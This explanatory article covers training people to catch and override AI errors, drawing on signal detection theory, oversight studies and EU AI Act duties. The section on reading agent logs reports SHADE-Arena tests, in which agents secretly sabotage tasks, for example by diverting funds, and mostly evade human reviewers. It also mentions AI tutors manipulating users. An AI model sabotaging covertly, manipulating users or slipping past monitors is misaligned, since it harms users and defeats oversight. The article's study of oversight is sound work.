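# Training people to detect unfamiliar AI failures and override them under stress

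## What people are asked to catch, and how success is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. That person may be a nurse who receives an automated alert, a content moderator, or a lawyer checking a language model's draft. Employers and legislators rely on such people to notice and overrule wrong outputs, sometimes within seconds and in situations the system's developers never planned for. Training for the job includes instruction about how AI systems fail, practice on examples of failure, exercises in judging one's own confidence, and rehearsal under stress. Much of the research comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

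A case from a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, shows what the job involves. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, nurse Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that hospital protocol then called for a large, immediate dose of intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not handle that much fluid, and he warned that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

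The alert in Henderson was only a flag on a screen. A language model might instead write a fluent paragraph that mentions the low blood pressure, cites the protocol and recommends fluids. That advice would be just as wrong for a dialysis patient, and the nurse would still have a minute or two to notice that something about this patient does not fit it.

Hart *overrode* the recommendation by rejecting it and acting on another judgement. He also *contested* it by challenging it openly in front of a superior who accepted it. A nurse who noticed the catheter, kept quiet and gave the fluids would have detected the problem without doing either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly separates monitoring, which depends on what a person can notice and know, from intervention, which depends on having the opportunity, capability and resources to stop or override the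 system. If a test records only the final action, assessors cannot tell whether a trainee missed the error or saw it and gave way.

### Kinds of error

An *out-of-distribution failure* is an error on an input or situation unlike those on which developers trained or tested the system. For example, a sepsis model built on adult records might fail this way on a newborn. An *ordinary error* occurs on a case similar to those used in training or testing. Every predictive system gets some routine cases wrong, and its developers may know the error rate quite precisely. A *planted error* is a wrong output that an experimenter or trainer inserts on purpose, usually because a test needs cases where someone knows the right answer.

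Planted errors can imitate either of the other kinds, but they tend to be simple because somebody has to write them and be certain that they are wrong. Catching a planted wrong dose shows that a trainee can catch wrong doses, but doesn't necessarily show that she can catch other kinds of error.

"Unfamiliar" also has two meanings here. An input can be unfamiliar to the system but routine for a supervisor who has, for example, looked after hundreds of dialysis patients. It can also be unfamiliar to both, in which case the supervisor's experience helps much less. People on a ward or in a control room seldom know what was in the training data, so they cannot identify a case as out-of-distribution, but they can notice when it looks odd to them or when an output conflicts with something they can see.

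Neither account of the Henderson case establishes an out-of-distribution failure in the strict sense, since hospital records contain plenty of dialysis patients. The woman may even have had sepsis, in which case the flag was right and the mistake was responding to it with fluids. Anyone scoring overrides therefore has to decide beforehand whether the output is the flag or the treatment that follows from it, and what makes that output wrong. The second decision is sometimes contentious. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that a person can look for unfair outputs the same way they look for inaccurate ones, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

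Researchers also have names for the ways supervisors fail. *Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation, as the charge nurse wanted Hart to do. An *omission error* is failing to act because the automation raised no alarm, as when the sepsis model misses a patient who has sepsis and nobody checks the patient.

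### Four outcomes

An output is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or overrides it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Miss (over-reliance) | Hit (the person catches the error) |
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | False alarm (under-reliance, a needless override) |

The labels come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence. Here the "signal" is an error by the AI system, which can be confusing because many AI systems raise alarms of their own. If a sepsis model flags a healthy patient, the flag is a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but a supervisor who rejects it scores a hit because the model's output was wrong. Commission and omission errors both fall in the top left cell.

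Two rates summarize the table. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the person overrides, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the person overrides. Subtracting each rate from 100% gives the other two cells, which are the shares of wrong and correct outputs that the person accepts.

A test needs to measure both how often trainees reject the AI's mistakes and how often they reject its correct answers, and it is easy to build one that measures only the first. The entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a memory test in which people see 25 faces and then say whether they recognise each of the same 25. Someone with no memory at all who answers "yes" every time scores 100%. A training exercise made up entirely of AI mistakes has the same flaw, because a trainee who rejects everything passes.

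### Discrimination and suspicion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between *discrimination*, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the *criterion*, how much suspicion a person needs before overriding. It assumes that every output gives the reviewer some feeling of wrongness. The strength of this feeling follows one bell curve for right outputs and another for wrong ones. Wrong outputs produce a stronger feeling on average, but the curves overlap. The reviewer sets a cut-off and overrides any output that produces a stronger feeling than that. Discrimination is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and the criterion is the position of the cut-off.

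In the simplest version of the theory, where both curves have the same spread, the measures are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(98%) is about 2. A d′ of zero means that the person overrides right and wrong outputs equally often. A c of zero means that the cut-off is midway between the curves, and a negative c means that the person overrides readily. Some authors reverse the sign. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from AI, a negative c means that the person is inclined to accept the advice.

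The encyclopedia gives an example of two people who remember faces equally well but have very different habits of answering. The first two rows below apply its figures to a reviewer of AI outputs before and after a course full of warnings. The third row adds the result a trainer would actually want.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Correct when half the outputs are wrong | d′ | c |
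|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 84% | 16% | 84% | about 2 | 0 |
| More suspicious | 98% | 50% | 74% | about 2 | about −1 |
| Better at telling them apart | 93% | 7% | 93% | about 3 | 0 |

The suspicious reviewer catches the most errors of the three. By hit rate alone, her course was the best, although her d′ has not changed. Her overall accuracy drops, but accuracy alone does not show why, and with other numbers a shift in c can leave it unchanged. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI-assisted decisions have the same problem, because accuracy and rates of agreement with the AI do not show whether a design has moved the threshold at which people accept evidence.

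*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a large shift of this kind, in language models rather than people. Five models audited restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error, such as an option that exceeded the user's budget. The experimenters varied how much detail each recommendation included about how it had been checked. Pooled over the five models, the hit rate was 99.3% with no account of the checking and 100% with the most detailed one. In the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate (the share of correct recommendations it rejected) rose from 58% to 96%, while two of the other models barely changed.

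Chen and colleagues always displayed the review that exposed each planted error, so their experiment provides little evidence about hidden errors and none about human trainees. Their check on rejections is worth copying, though. They recorded whether each rejection of a wrong recommendation named the criterion that the recommendation had broken, and 98% did. Without that check, a reviewer who rejected half of all recommendations would get credit for errors she caught by luck.

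Small tests distort d′ as well. A perfect hit rate has no finite z, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors. A trainee who catches 5 planted errors out of 5 then gets a corrected hit rate of 92% and a z of about 1.4, while one who catches 50 out of 50 gets 99% and about 2.3. The difference, nearly one unit of d′, comes only from the length of the test.

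### When an override is worth it

How suspicious a reviewer ought to be depends on costs. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, C_miss the cost of accepting a wrong output, and C_false the cost of overriding a right one. Suppose for now that overriding a wrong output repairs the error. Accepting then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Overriding is cheaper when

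p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a needless override, a supervisor should override whenever the chance of an error is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. A supervisor who thinks the output is 90% likely to be right should still override it, because the chance of an error is 10%.

The threshold depends on the assumption about repair. If the person's own judgement fixes only half of the wrong outputs and leaves the rest as bad as before, C_miss is halved in the formula and the threshold rises to about 9.5%. In an out-of-distribution case, the person may have no better answer than the AI's, and so has less reason to override.

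Errors are often rare, so a reviewer can catch most of them and still have mostly needless overrides. If 2% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and overrides 10% of the correct outputs will catch 16 of the 20 errors and override 98 of the 980 correct outputs. About six in seven of her overrides are needless, and a manager reading the log might conclude that she is getting in the way.

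This reviewer is well worth having if a miss counts as 19 units of loss and a needless override as one. Accepting every output would lose 20 × 19 = 380 units, while her 4 misses and 98 needless overrides lose 76 + 98 = 174. In the table above, the warning-heavy course raises the reviewer's loss from about 218 units per 1,000 outputs to about 498, which is worse than having no reviewer. She misses almost nothing after the course, but she overrides 490 right outputs. The reviewer whose discrimination improved loses about 95 units. The suspicious reviewer would compare better if misses were weighted more heavily, so a programme has to state its weights before it can judge whether a shift in criterion helped or did harm.

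The base rate of errors matters as much as the consequences of each mistake. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse interviewed by Scientific American, estimates that roughly half the alerts his colleagues receive from a central monitoring team are false. If half of 1,000 outputs were wrong, the reviewer who catches 80% of errors and overrides 10% of correct outputs would catch 500 × 0.8 = 400 errors and make 50 needless overrides, so her log would look excellent even though her skill had not changed.

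In signal detection theory, the same rule sets the best criterion at the point that maximises expected value, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains for people who work with automated aids. In the example with 2% errors and a 5% threshold, a warning sign justifies an override if it is at least 2.6 times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one, because that raises the probability of error from 2% to 5%. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the best c is then about +0.5, which leans slightly towards accepting outputs, even though each miss does 19 times as much harm as a needless override.

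All of this assumes that people can estimate the chance of an error with some accuracy. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. When a well-calibrated reviewer calls outputs 70% likely to be right, about 70% of them are. Researchers measure calibration with tools such as the Brier score and the calibration curve. Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to tell correct outputs from errors. If 980 of the 1,000 outputs are right, a reviewer who rates every one 98% likely to be right is perfectly calibrated but cannot pick out a single error. A reviewer who can pick out errors still needs calibration to use a 5% threshold. If she estimates a 2% chance of error when the true chance is 10%, she will accept outputs that she should reject.

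### The dispute over training

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems. They concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They made a narrower claim about complacency, that simple practice does not overcome it. They considered attention central to both problems. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. On that account, telling a nurse with six patients about automation bias does not reduce the demands on her attention.

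*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists training among the ways researchers have found to improve people's ability to oversee AI systems, but notes that the benefits seem inconsistent.

These positions are closer than they sound. "Prevent" is a strict standard, and a course that cut misses from 40% to 25% would fail it while still doing a lot of good. Some reported gains may be shifts in criterion, if the study counted the errors people caught but paid little attention to the correct outputs they rejected. Trainees who do well on one task in a quiet room also have not faced the conditions in which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency. Training often has people practise on particular failures, and testing them on those same failures does not show whether the skill *transfers* to failures or conditions they did not practise. Parasuraman and Manzey's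 review also predates AI systems that write fluent justifications for their own answers, so applying its conclusion to those systems is an extrapolation, though not obviously a wrong one.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies and unexpected performance, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hart had the competence, but he and the charge nurse were arguing about whether he had the authority.

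The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments leave the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postpone the high-risk rules to 2027 for some systems and 2028 for others, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also allow the European Commission to limit several requirements, including Article 14, for AI in certain regulated products whose own safety law already gives equal protection.

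The change to Article 4, on AI literacy, goes further. The article used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's experience and the context in which they use the system. Under the new text, this duty "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any individual. Legislators said they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of member-state representatives must recommend common objectives.

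An employer can therefore meet Article 4 by running a reasonable course, even if no one who takes it gets better at catching errors. Articles 14 and 26 go further and call for effective oversight and necessary competence, but they set no hit rate, false-alarm rate or test. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum write that whoever checks compliance can choose between a checklist, which is simple but may be ineffective, and an experiment with real overseers, which takes a lot of resources. They also note that oversight settings vary widely.

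## Finding out which failures a person can notice

Before writing a course, a designer needs to know which errors people already catch without training and what they notice when they do. A reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones only if they differ in some way she can see before deciding. That difference is a *cue*. Training may teach people to use a cue that most of them miss. Without a cue, d′, the measure of how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones, stays at zero however long the course lasts, and the course can only make them more or less suspicious.

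Three kinds of cues can help a person notice an AI failure: the input looks unfamiliar, the output looks implausible, or evidence from outside the AI system conflicts with the output. The dialysis catheter in Henderson was an example of outside evidence.

To measure the baseline, the designer gives untrained people from the intended group a mixture of right and wrong outputs and records what they override and why. Asking them afterwards whether they noticed any errors is a poor substitute. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 81.6% of the participants who received no warning said at the end that they had detected errors in the AI's results. They evidently knew the AI made mistakes, but may not have been able to tell which outputs were wrong.

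The designer can also learn from the errors people missed by going back and pointing each person to the detail that revealed the error. If they now see the problem, they probably weren't looking there, which is a promising sign for training. If they still don't see it, they may lack the knowledge to interpret the detail, or the detail may be a weak cue.

### When the input looks unfamiliar

A supervisor may notice that a case is unlike the ones a system normally handles. She has no such cue when the case is new to the system but looks ordinary to her, or when she never sees the input. Statisticians call a change in the inputs *covariate shift* if the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how people rely on machine learning models under such a shift.

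Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, deliberately created differences between training and test data. In two tasks, they trained simple models on defendants in their mid-twenties or older, then had the models predict whether younger defendants would violate the terms of pretrial release or reoffend within two years. In a third task, they trained a model to identify a person's profession from an online biography, using biographies of at least 281 characters, and tested it on shorter ones as well. Neither a 22-year-old defendant nor a short biography looks unusual, so only someone who knew the training data would think to worry about the model's predictions.

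The table gives the accuracy of people working without AI help and of the AI alone.

| Task | People, in-distribution | AI, in-distribution | People, out-of-distribution | AI, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often when the cases were out-of-distribution, which might mean they had noticed something. However, Liu and colleagues pooled people who saw the predictions with people who never did, so part of the pattern may come from the cases themselves. In the profession task, people agreed with the AI more often on the out-of-distribution biographies. People with AI help did not reliably beat the AI alone in any of the tasks, even on out-of-distribution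 cases.

The last row also shows why an unfamiliar input is a reason to look harder but not, by itself, a reason to override. The AI was still right about 77% of the short biographies, while unaided people were right about 68%. A reviewer who learned to replace the AI's answer with her own guess on every short biography would have made the results worse. The percentages are dated because these were linear classifiers, far simpler than current systems, but reviewers still face the problem of a boundary they can't see.

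With language models, nobody can draw a boundary as neat as "under 25". Instead, people expect a model that has answered one question correctly to manage others that seem related. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured this habit by asking people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showing them how a model had answered a different question, and then asking again. The study collected almost 19,000 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed a consistent pattern, and a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to make people revise.

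This way of generalising works reasonably well for people. Someone who can calculate a marginal propensity to consume can normally do sums. But Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, got a question about that calculation right and failed a plain arithmetic question. It also solved a puzzle about players swapping positions in a soccer team and failed another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who had seen the model answer one question correctly became more confident that it would get the other one right.

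A better model can lead people to accept more errors. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is strictly better, but a user who watches it solve a multivariable problem will probably give it single-variable problems too. If there are 100 questions of each type, the first model's user hands over the 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers, while the second model's user hands over all 300 and gets 100 wrong answers.

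The study found some evidence of this effect in real models. Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when users needed to be only 50% confident before relying on a model, and worst when they needed to be 99% confident. The differences at 99% were tiny, though, and the analysis used a statistical prediction of people's beliefs. Newer models have replaced all eight and would probably get these questions right. The study is still useful evidence about people, although their expectations may change as they gain experience with AI. A baseline test should therefore include questions the system gets wrong that closely resemble ones it gets right, since people are likely to trust its answers to them.

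### When the output looks implausible

An output can also look wrong in itself, like a dose ten times larger than usual. To notice this, the reviewer needs some idea of what a right answer looks like. This cue is missing when the wrong answer falls within the range she finds believable, and a fluent explanation can widen that range.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student exercise in their own subject with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which of the answer's five parts were correct, so the teachers had everything they needed to work out the right mark. The mark was too harsh for some exercises, which had four correct parts and deserved 8, and too lenient for others, which had one correct part and deserved 2. The experimenters randomly told teachers that either a colleague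 or an AI system had given the mark.

Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the experimenters measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be 3 points out. When the original mark was harsh, teachers were on average 1.39 points out if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.59 if they thought an AI had. The study's headline figure, that the AI label made this error 22% larger, comes from a regression that estimated the difference at 0.30 points. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the original mark was lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

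The remaining error matters more to a course designer than the label does. Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting, yet on harsh marks their final marks were still off by an average of about half of the original 3 points. Some may have missed the mistake, while others may have seen it but preferred a compromise or disagreed with the marking scheme. We can't tell which from the final mark. No teacher reviewed a correct mark, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate and no d′. Including errors in both directions helps somewhat, since a teacher who marks everything generously would appear accurate on the harsh marks but inaccurate on the lenient ones.

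Teachers' attitudes to the AI were a poor guide to their behaviour. They rated it as less able and less fair than a colleague, but deferred to it more when it was harsh. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect on harsh marks to the AI's perceived ability and responsibility. That is hard to reconcile with the low average ratings, which teachers gave after choosing a mark. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or described themselves as confident with technology. An employer that exempts its keenest AI users from training could therefore miss the people who need it most.

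People have less to check an AI's answers against when the material is harder. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions ranging from reading comprehension to graduate-level science. Participants saw the two likeliest answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, with a brief explanation of each. The analysis covers 122 of the questions on which the model was least confident, and the model got 76 of them wrong. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

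If every rejected suggestion counts as an override, the hit rate is 39% and the false-alarm rate is 23%. That gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about +0.5, so participants were only slightly able to distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones and leaned towards accepting suggestions. The estimate is rough, since people who adopted a suggestion on questions the model got wrong were still right 22% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct.

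People who rejected a wrong suggestion reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Under the assumptions of the earlier formula, with a miss 19 times as bad as a needless override, a repair rate that low raises the probability of error needed to justify an override from 5% to about 15%. Many of these participants did not know enough to do better, and a course in critical reading will not teach them the subject knowledge they lack, such as chemistry. On the questions the model got wrong, people were right only 19.3% of the time unaided and 24.6% of the time when they saw its suggestions, a difference that could be chance.

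Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped when they made checking easier, for instance by giving the reader of a long story one specific claim to look for. On tedious tasks, people tended to use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. They also often fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second even when it was right. A trainer can at least try to change these habits.

Some systems display a confidence level, which a reviewer might use as a warning sign. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Their AI identified the city in a photograph with 70% accuracy, and its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of the 42 people who worked with the overconfident version recognised it as overconfident,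 and 29% of another 42 recognised the underconfident version as underconfident. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would have been right 33% of the time on average.

These participants had little evidence for judging the AI, because nobody told them which of its answers were right. Even with feedback, they would have needed about 84 photographs for an observed accuracy of 70% to be two standard errors below a claimed 80%. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave people feedback and told them how the AI's confidence differed from its accuracy. About three quarters then recognised the problem, but they also rejected more of the overconfident AI's correct advice.

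### When independent evidence disagrees

Independent evidence is information that the AI neither used nor produced. The reviewer may get it by examining a patient, phoning a customer or looking up the original document. It can expose an error even when the input looks ordinary and the output sounds sensible. The reviewer lacks this cue when no such information exists, when it arrives after the decision, or when a source that seems independent repeats the AI's output. A second answer from the same model is a weak check for this reason, and so is the opinion of a colleague who has already read the first answer.

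*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as statistically independent of what they themselves knew.

The second mistake matters for anyone who uses agreement as a check. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and that a certain shadow on an X-ray is four times as likely in patients who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should estimate about a 31% chance of disease. If the AI then flags the image because of the same shadow, the chance is still 31%, but a radiologist who counts the flag as a separate finding of equal strength will estimate 64%. A course could plausibly teach reviewers to ask what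 information a second opinion is based on, provided that they can find out.

People may also fail to use independent evidence they already have. DHInsights describes experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients recovered at the same rate with and without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice. Noticing would have required comparing recovery rates across many patients. A trainer could teach doctors to make that comparison, but a running tally on the screen might be more reliable.

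### Reading the records of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as sending emails or moving money, and its supervisor may have to read a long log of them. Wrong actions are usually rare, so most of the supervisor's queries will be about actions that were fine. If one action in a log of 300 is wrong, a supervisor who queries only 2% of the correct ones will still make about six needless queries.

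Xu and colleagues included 106 logs from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an agent does a legitimate task while secretly trying to complete a harmful one. The agent had succeeded at both in 71 of the logs. Participants judged whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. On the 64 logs set aside for the final analysis, individual participants were right 43.8% of the time and the majority answer 42.2%. GPT-5-mini scored 57.8%.

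About two thirds of the logs in the full set contained sabotage, far more than should be expected in ordinary work. A person who called every log suspicious would have scored about 67%, so the low scores suggest that people were too ready to call an agent innocent. Accuracy alone can't show how much of the error came from this tendency and how much from difficulty telling sabotage from honest work. The participants were experienced online raters but not specialists in AI agents, and they averaged about three minutes per question across the whole study, which is not long for reading an agent's log.

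They did much better on conversations in which an AI tutor tried to manipulate a user, for example into clicking a suspicious link. Individual accuracy on these conversations was 77.8%. In the agent logs, people tended to catch frauds they might recognise from everyday life and miss sabotage that looked like routine work, such as a wrong amount in an allocation. A reviewer can notice a wrong amount only by comparing the action with the original instruction. Trainees could practise that comparison, but software can do it faster and on every line.

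The interface can also draw attention away from a cue. In another part of the study, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and sent people those it had low confidence in. It turned a log of an agent secretly moving funds to an unauthorised account into 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None was about whether the agent was behaving suspiciously, and none went to a person. Reviewers could still see the original question and override the AI's answers, but the smaller questions didn't prompt them to look for deception. This method got every deception case in a small test set wrong.

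### Choosing between training, an alarm and more evidence

A designer can run a small trial to sort the failures a person can notice from those they can't. Someone who knows the subject well judges a mix of right and wrong outputs, using only the information that reviewers will have when they decide.

1. Ask the expert to separate the wrong outputs from the right ones, with as much time as she likes. If she can do it and can say what she looked for, the failure is a candidate for training. Then repeat the trial at working speed, because a cue that takes an hour to find is no use to someone with two minutes.
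2. If she can't, or can't do it fast enough, see whether software can. An *out-of-distribution score* estimates how far an input is from the training data. Park and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, turned such a score into a confidence score for users of health applications, and it helped them disregard the results that scored low. Because an unfamiliar input can still get a right answer, the designer should count the correct outputs that an alarm leads people to reject.
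3. If neither the expert nor the software can tell them apart, reviewers need independent evidence. The organisation has to provide it, with enough time to use it, or keep the AI away from those decisions.

The second step needs a new trial for each type of task. Xu and colleagues measured how often GPT-5-mini was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one when both were picked at random. On a mixed set of 191 questions, the best version of its confidence score was higher for the right answer about 81% of the time. On the deception tasks, which included the agent logs, every version they tried was close to 50%, so an alarm based on the model's confidence would have been little better than chance.

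## Teaching people how AI systems go wrong

When an AI failure leaves a cue that people can see, the easiest way to train them is to tell them about the failure. Instruction can range from one sentence on a screen to a course lasting several days. It can cover the fact that the system makes mistakes, how often and on what kinds of cases it makes them, and how to check for them.

Knowing the error rate can help a supervisor set her criterion, but it improves her discrimination only if it gets her to look for a cue she would otherwise have skipped. Teaching her how to check an output can improve her discrimination directly, if she has the time and knowledge to check it.

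### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments about an invented disease. Participants diagnosed each patient by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture of tissue. A simulated AI displayed its diagnosis above each picture. It was right on 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 40:60 mixture of colours. Anyone who looked carefully could see these errors.

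In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The groups followed the wrong advice 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the task. By then the uninformed students were following the AI more than they had at the start, while those who had read about the 20% error rate were about as careful as before. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate over the accuracy rate, but the two informed groups did not differ significantly.

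The warning more likely worked by getting people, from the beginning, to compare the advice with the picture than by teaching them the error rate. The uninformed students had followed the AI even though they had a good idea of how often it failed. At the end of the task, they estimated that it had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either of the other groups' estimates.

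The second experiment used a vaguer message, that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. People who read it followed wrong advice about 17% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who did not. On similarly difficult pictures where the AI was right, both groups rejected its advice about 6% of the time. The warned group was therefore better at telling wrong advice from right, since it caught more errors without needlessly overriding the AI more often.

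The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new participants, and most of the benefit disappeared. Vicente and Matute found that warned participants followed the wrong advice 32% of the time and unwarned participants 35%. A third group, who read the warning but worked without the AI, misjudged only 4% of the same pictures. A crude average of the vague warning's effect in the two experiments, weighted by the number of people who used the AI, is about 8 percentage points.

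Participants then judged more pictures with the AI switched off. The warned group got 15% of the critical pictures wrong, the unwarned group 24%, and the group that had never used the AI 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from absorbing the AI's bias, because the unwarned group differed significantly from the group without AI and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other either, which weakens their conclusion.

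A warning that AI can be wrong doesn't tell people what to do about it. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, explicitly told people to be sceptical. Their 131 participants first sorted 216 images on their own, either geometric shapes with a hidden rule or pictures that might be AI-generated. In a second session, a simulated AI advised them. Its accuracy started at about 90%, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over three blocks, and then returned to 90%.

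Before the second session, one group heard that the AI was very good at the task but made some errors, and that they should use it. A second group heard the same facts, plus advice to stay cautious, decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, and treat their intuition as a useful clue to its errors. The second group accepted 44% of the wrong advice and rejected 15% of the right advice, compared with 46% and 14% in the first group. Calculated from these pooled rates, d′, a measure of how well people told wrong advice from right, was about 1.2 in both groups.

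Peters and Scharlau used d′ differently, to measure how well people sorted the images. By that measure, people given the sceptical instruction gained slightly less than others from correct advice, and wrong advice harmed them about as much. Each task ran once in a laboratory and once online, and only one of the four experiments leaned in favour of scepticism.

The instruction may have failed because it didn't change how much participants trusted the AI. The two groups reported similar levels of trust and distrust, though participants did report less trust after the AI's advice got worse. Those who distrusted the AI more, whatever they had been told, tended to lose less from wrong advice and gain less from right advice. A shift in criterion would produce roughly this pattern, so a more forceful instruction might only have led participants to follow less wrong advice but reject more right advice.

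Trainers can also show people a weakness in the AI system. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 members of the British public an AI system that assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, a skin cancer. Each case came with a melanoma score, a map of the pixels that had influenced the score, and a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the training data. Before starting, some participants saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both. One group also saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

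This lesson is unusually relevant to out-of-distribution failures because it shows people a change that affects the model's predictions but would hardly affect a doctor's judgment. It was also the only version of the introduction that reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's actual performance. However, the set of 15 cases a person saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. People's ratings did not become steadily more accurate over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which predictions were correct.

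Ventura and colleagues asked people how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was, and participants had trouble telling these apart. Participants didn't have to accept or override any predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing the model get a blurred photograph wrong would make someone reject more of its mistakes.

### A five-minute text

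A text has room to explain why errors happen. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave one to Estonian students in their last year of high school. A control group read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The other group read the same introduction followed by a longer explanation:

- ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, so it can be fluent and wrong.
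- It makes mistakes in mathematics and logic, invents facts, and reproduces social biases.
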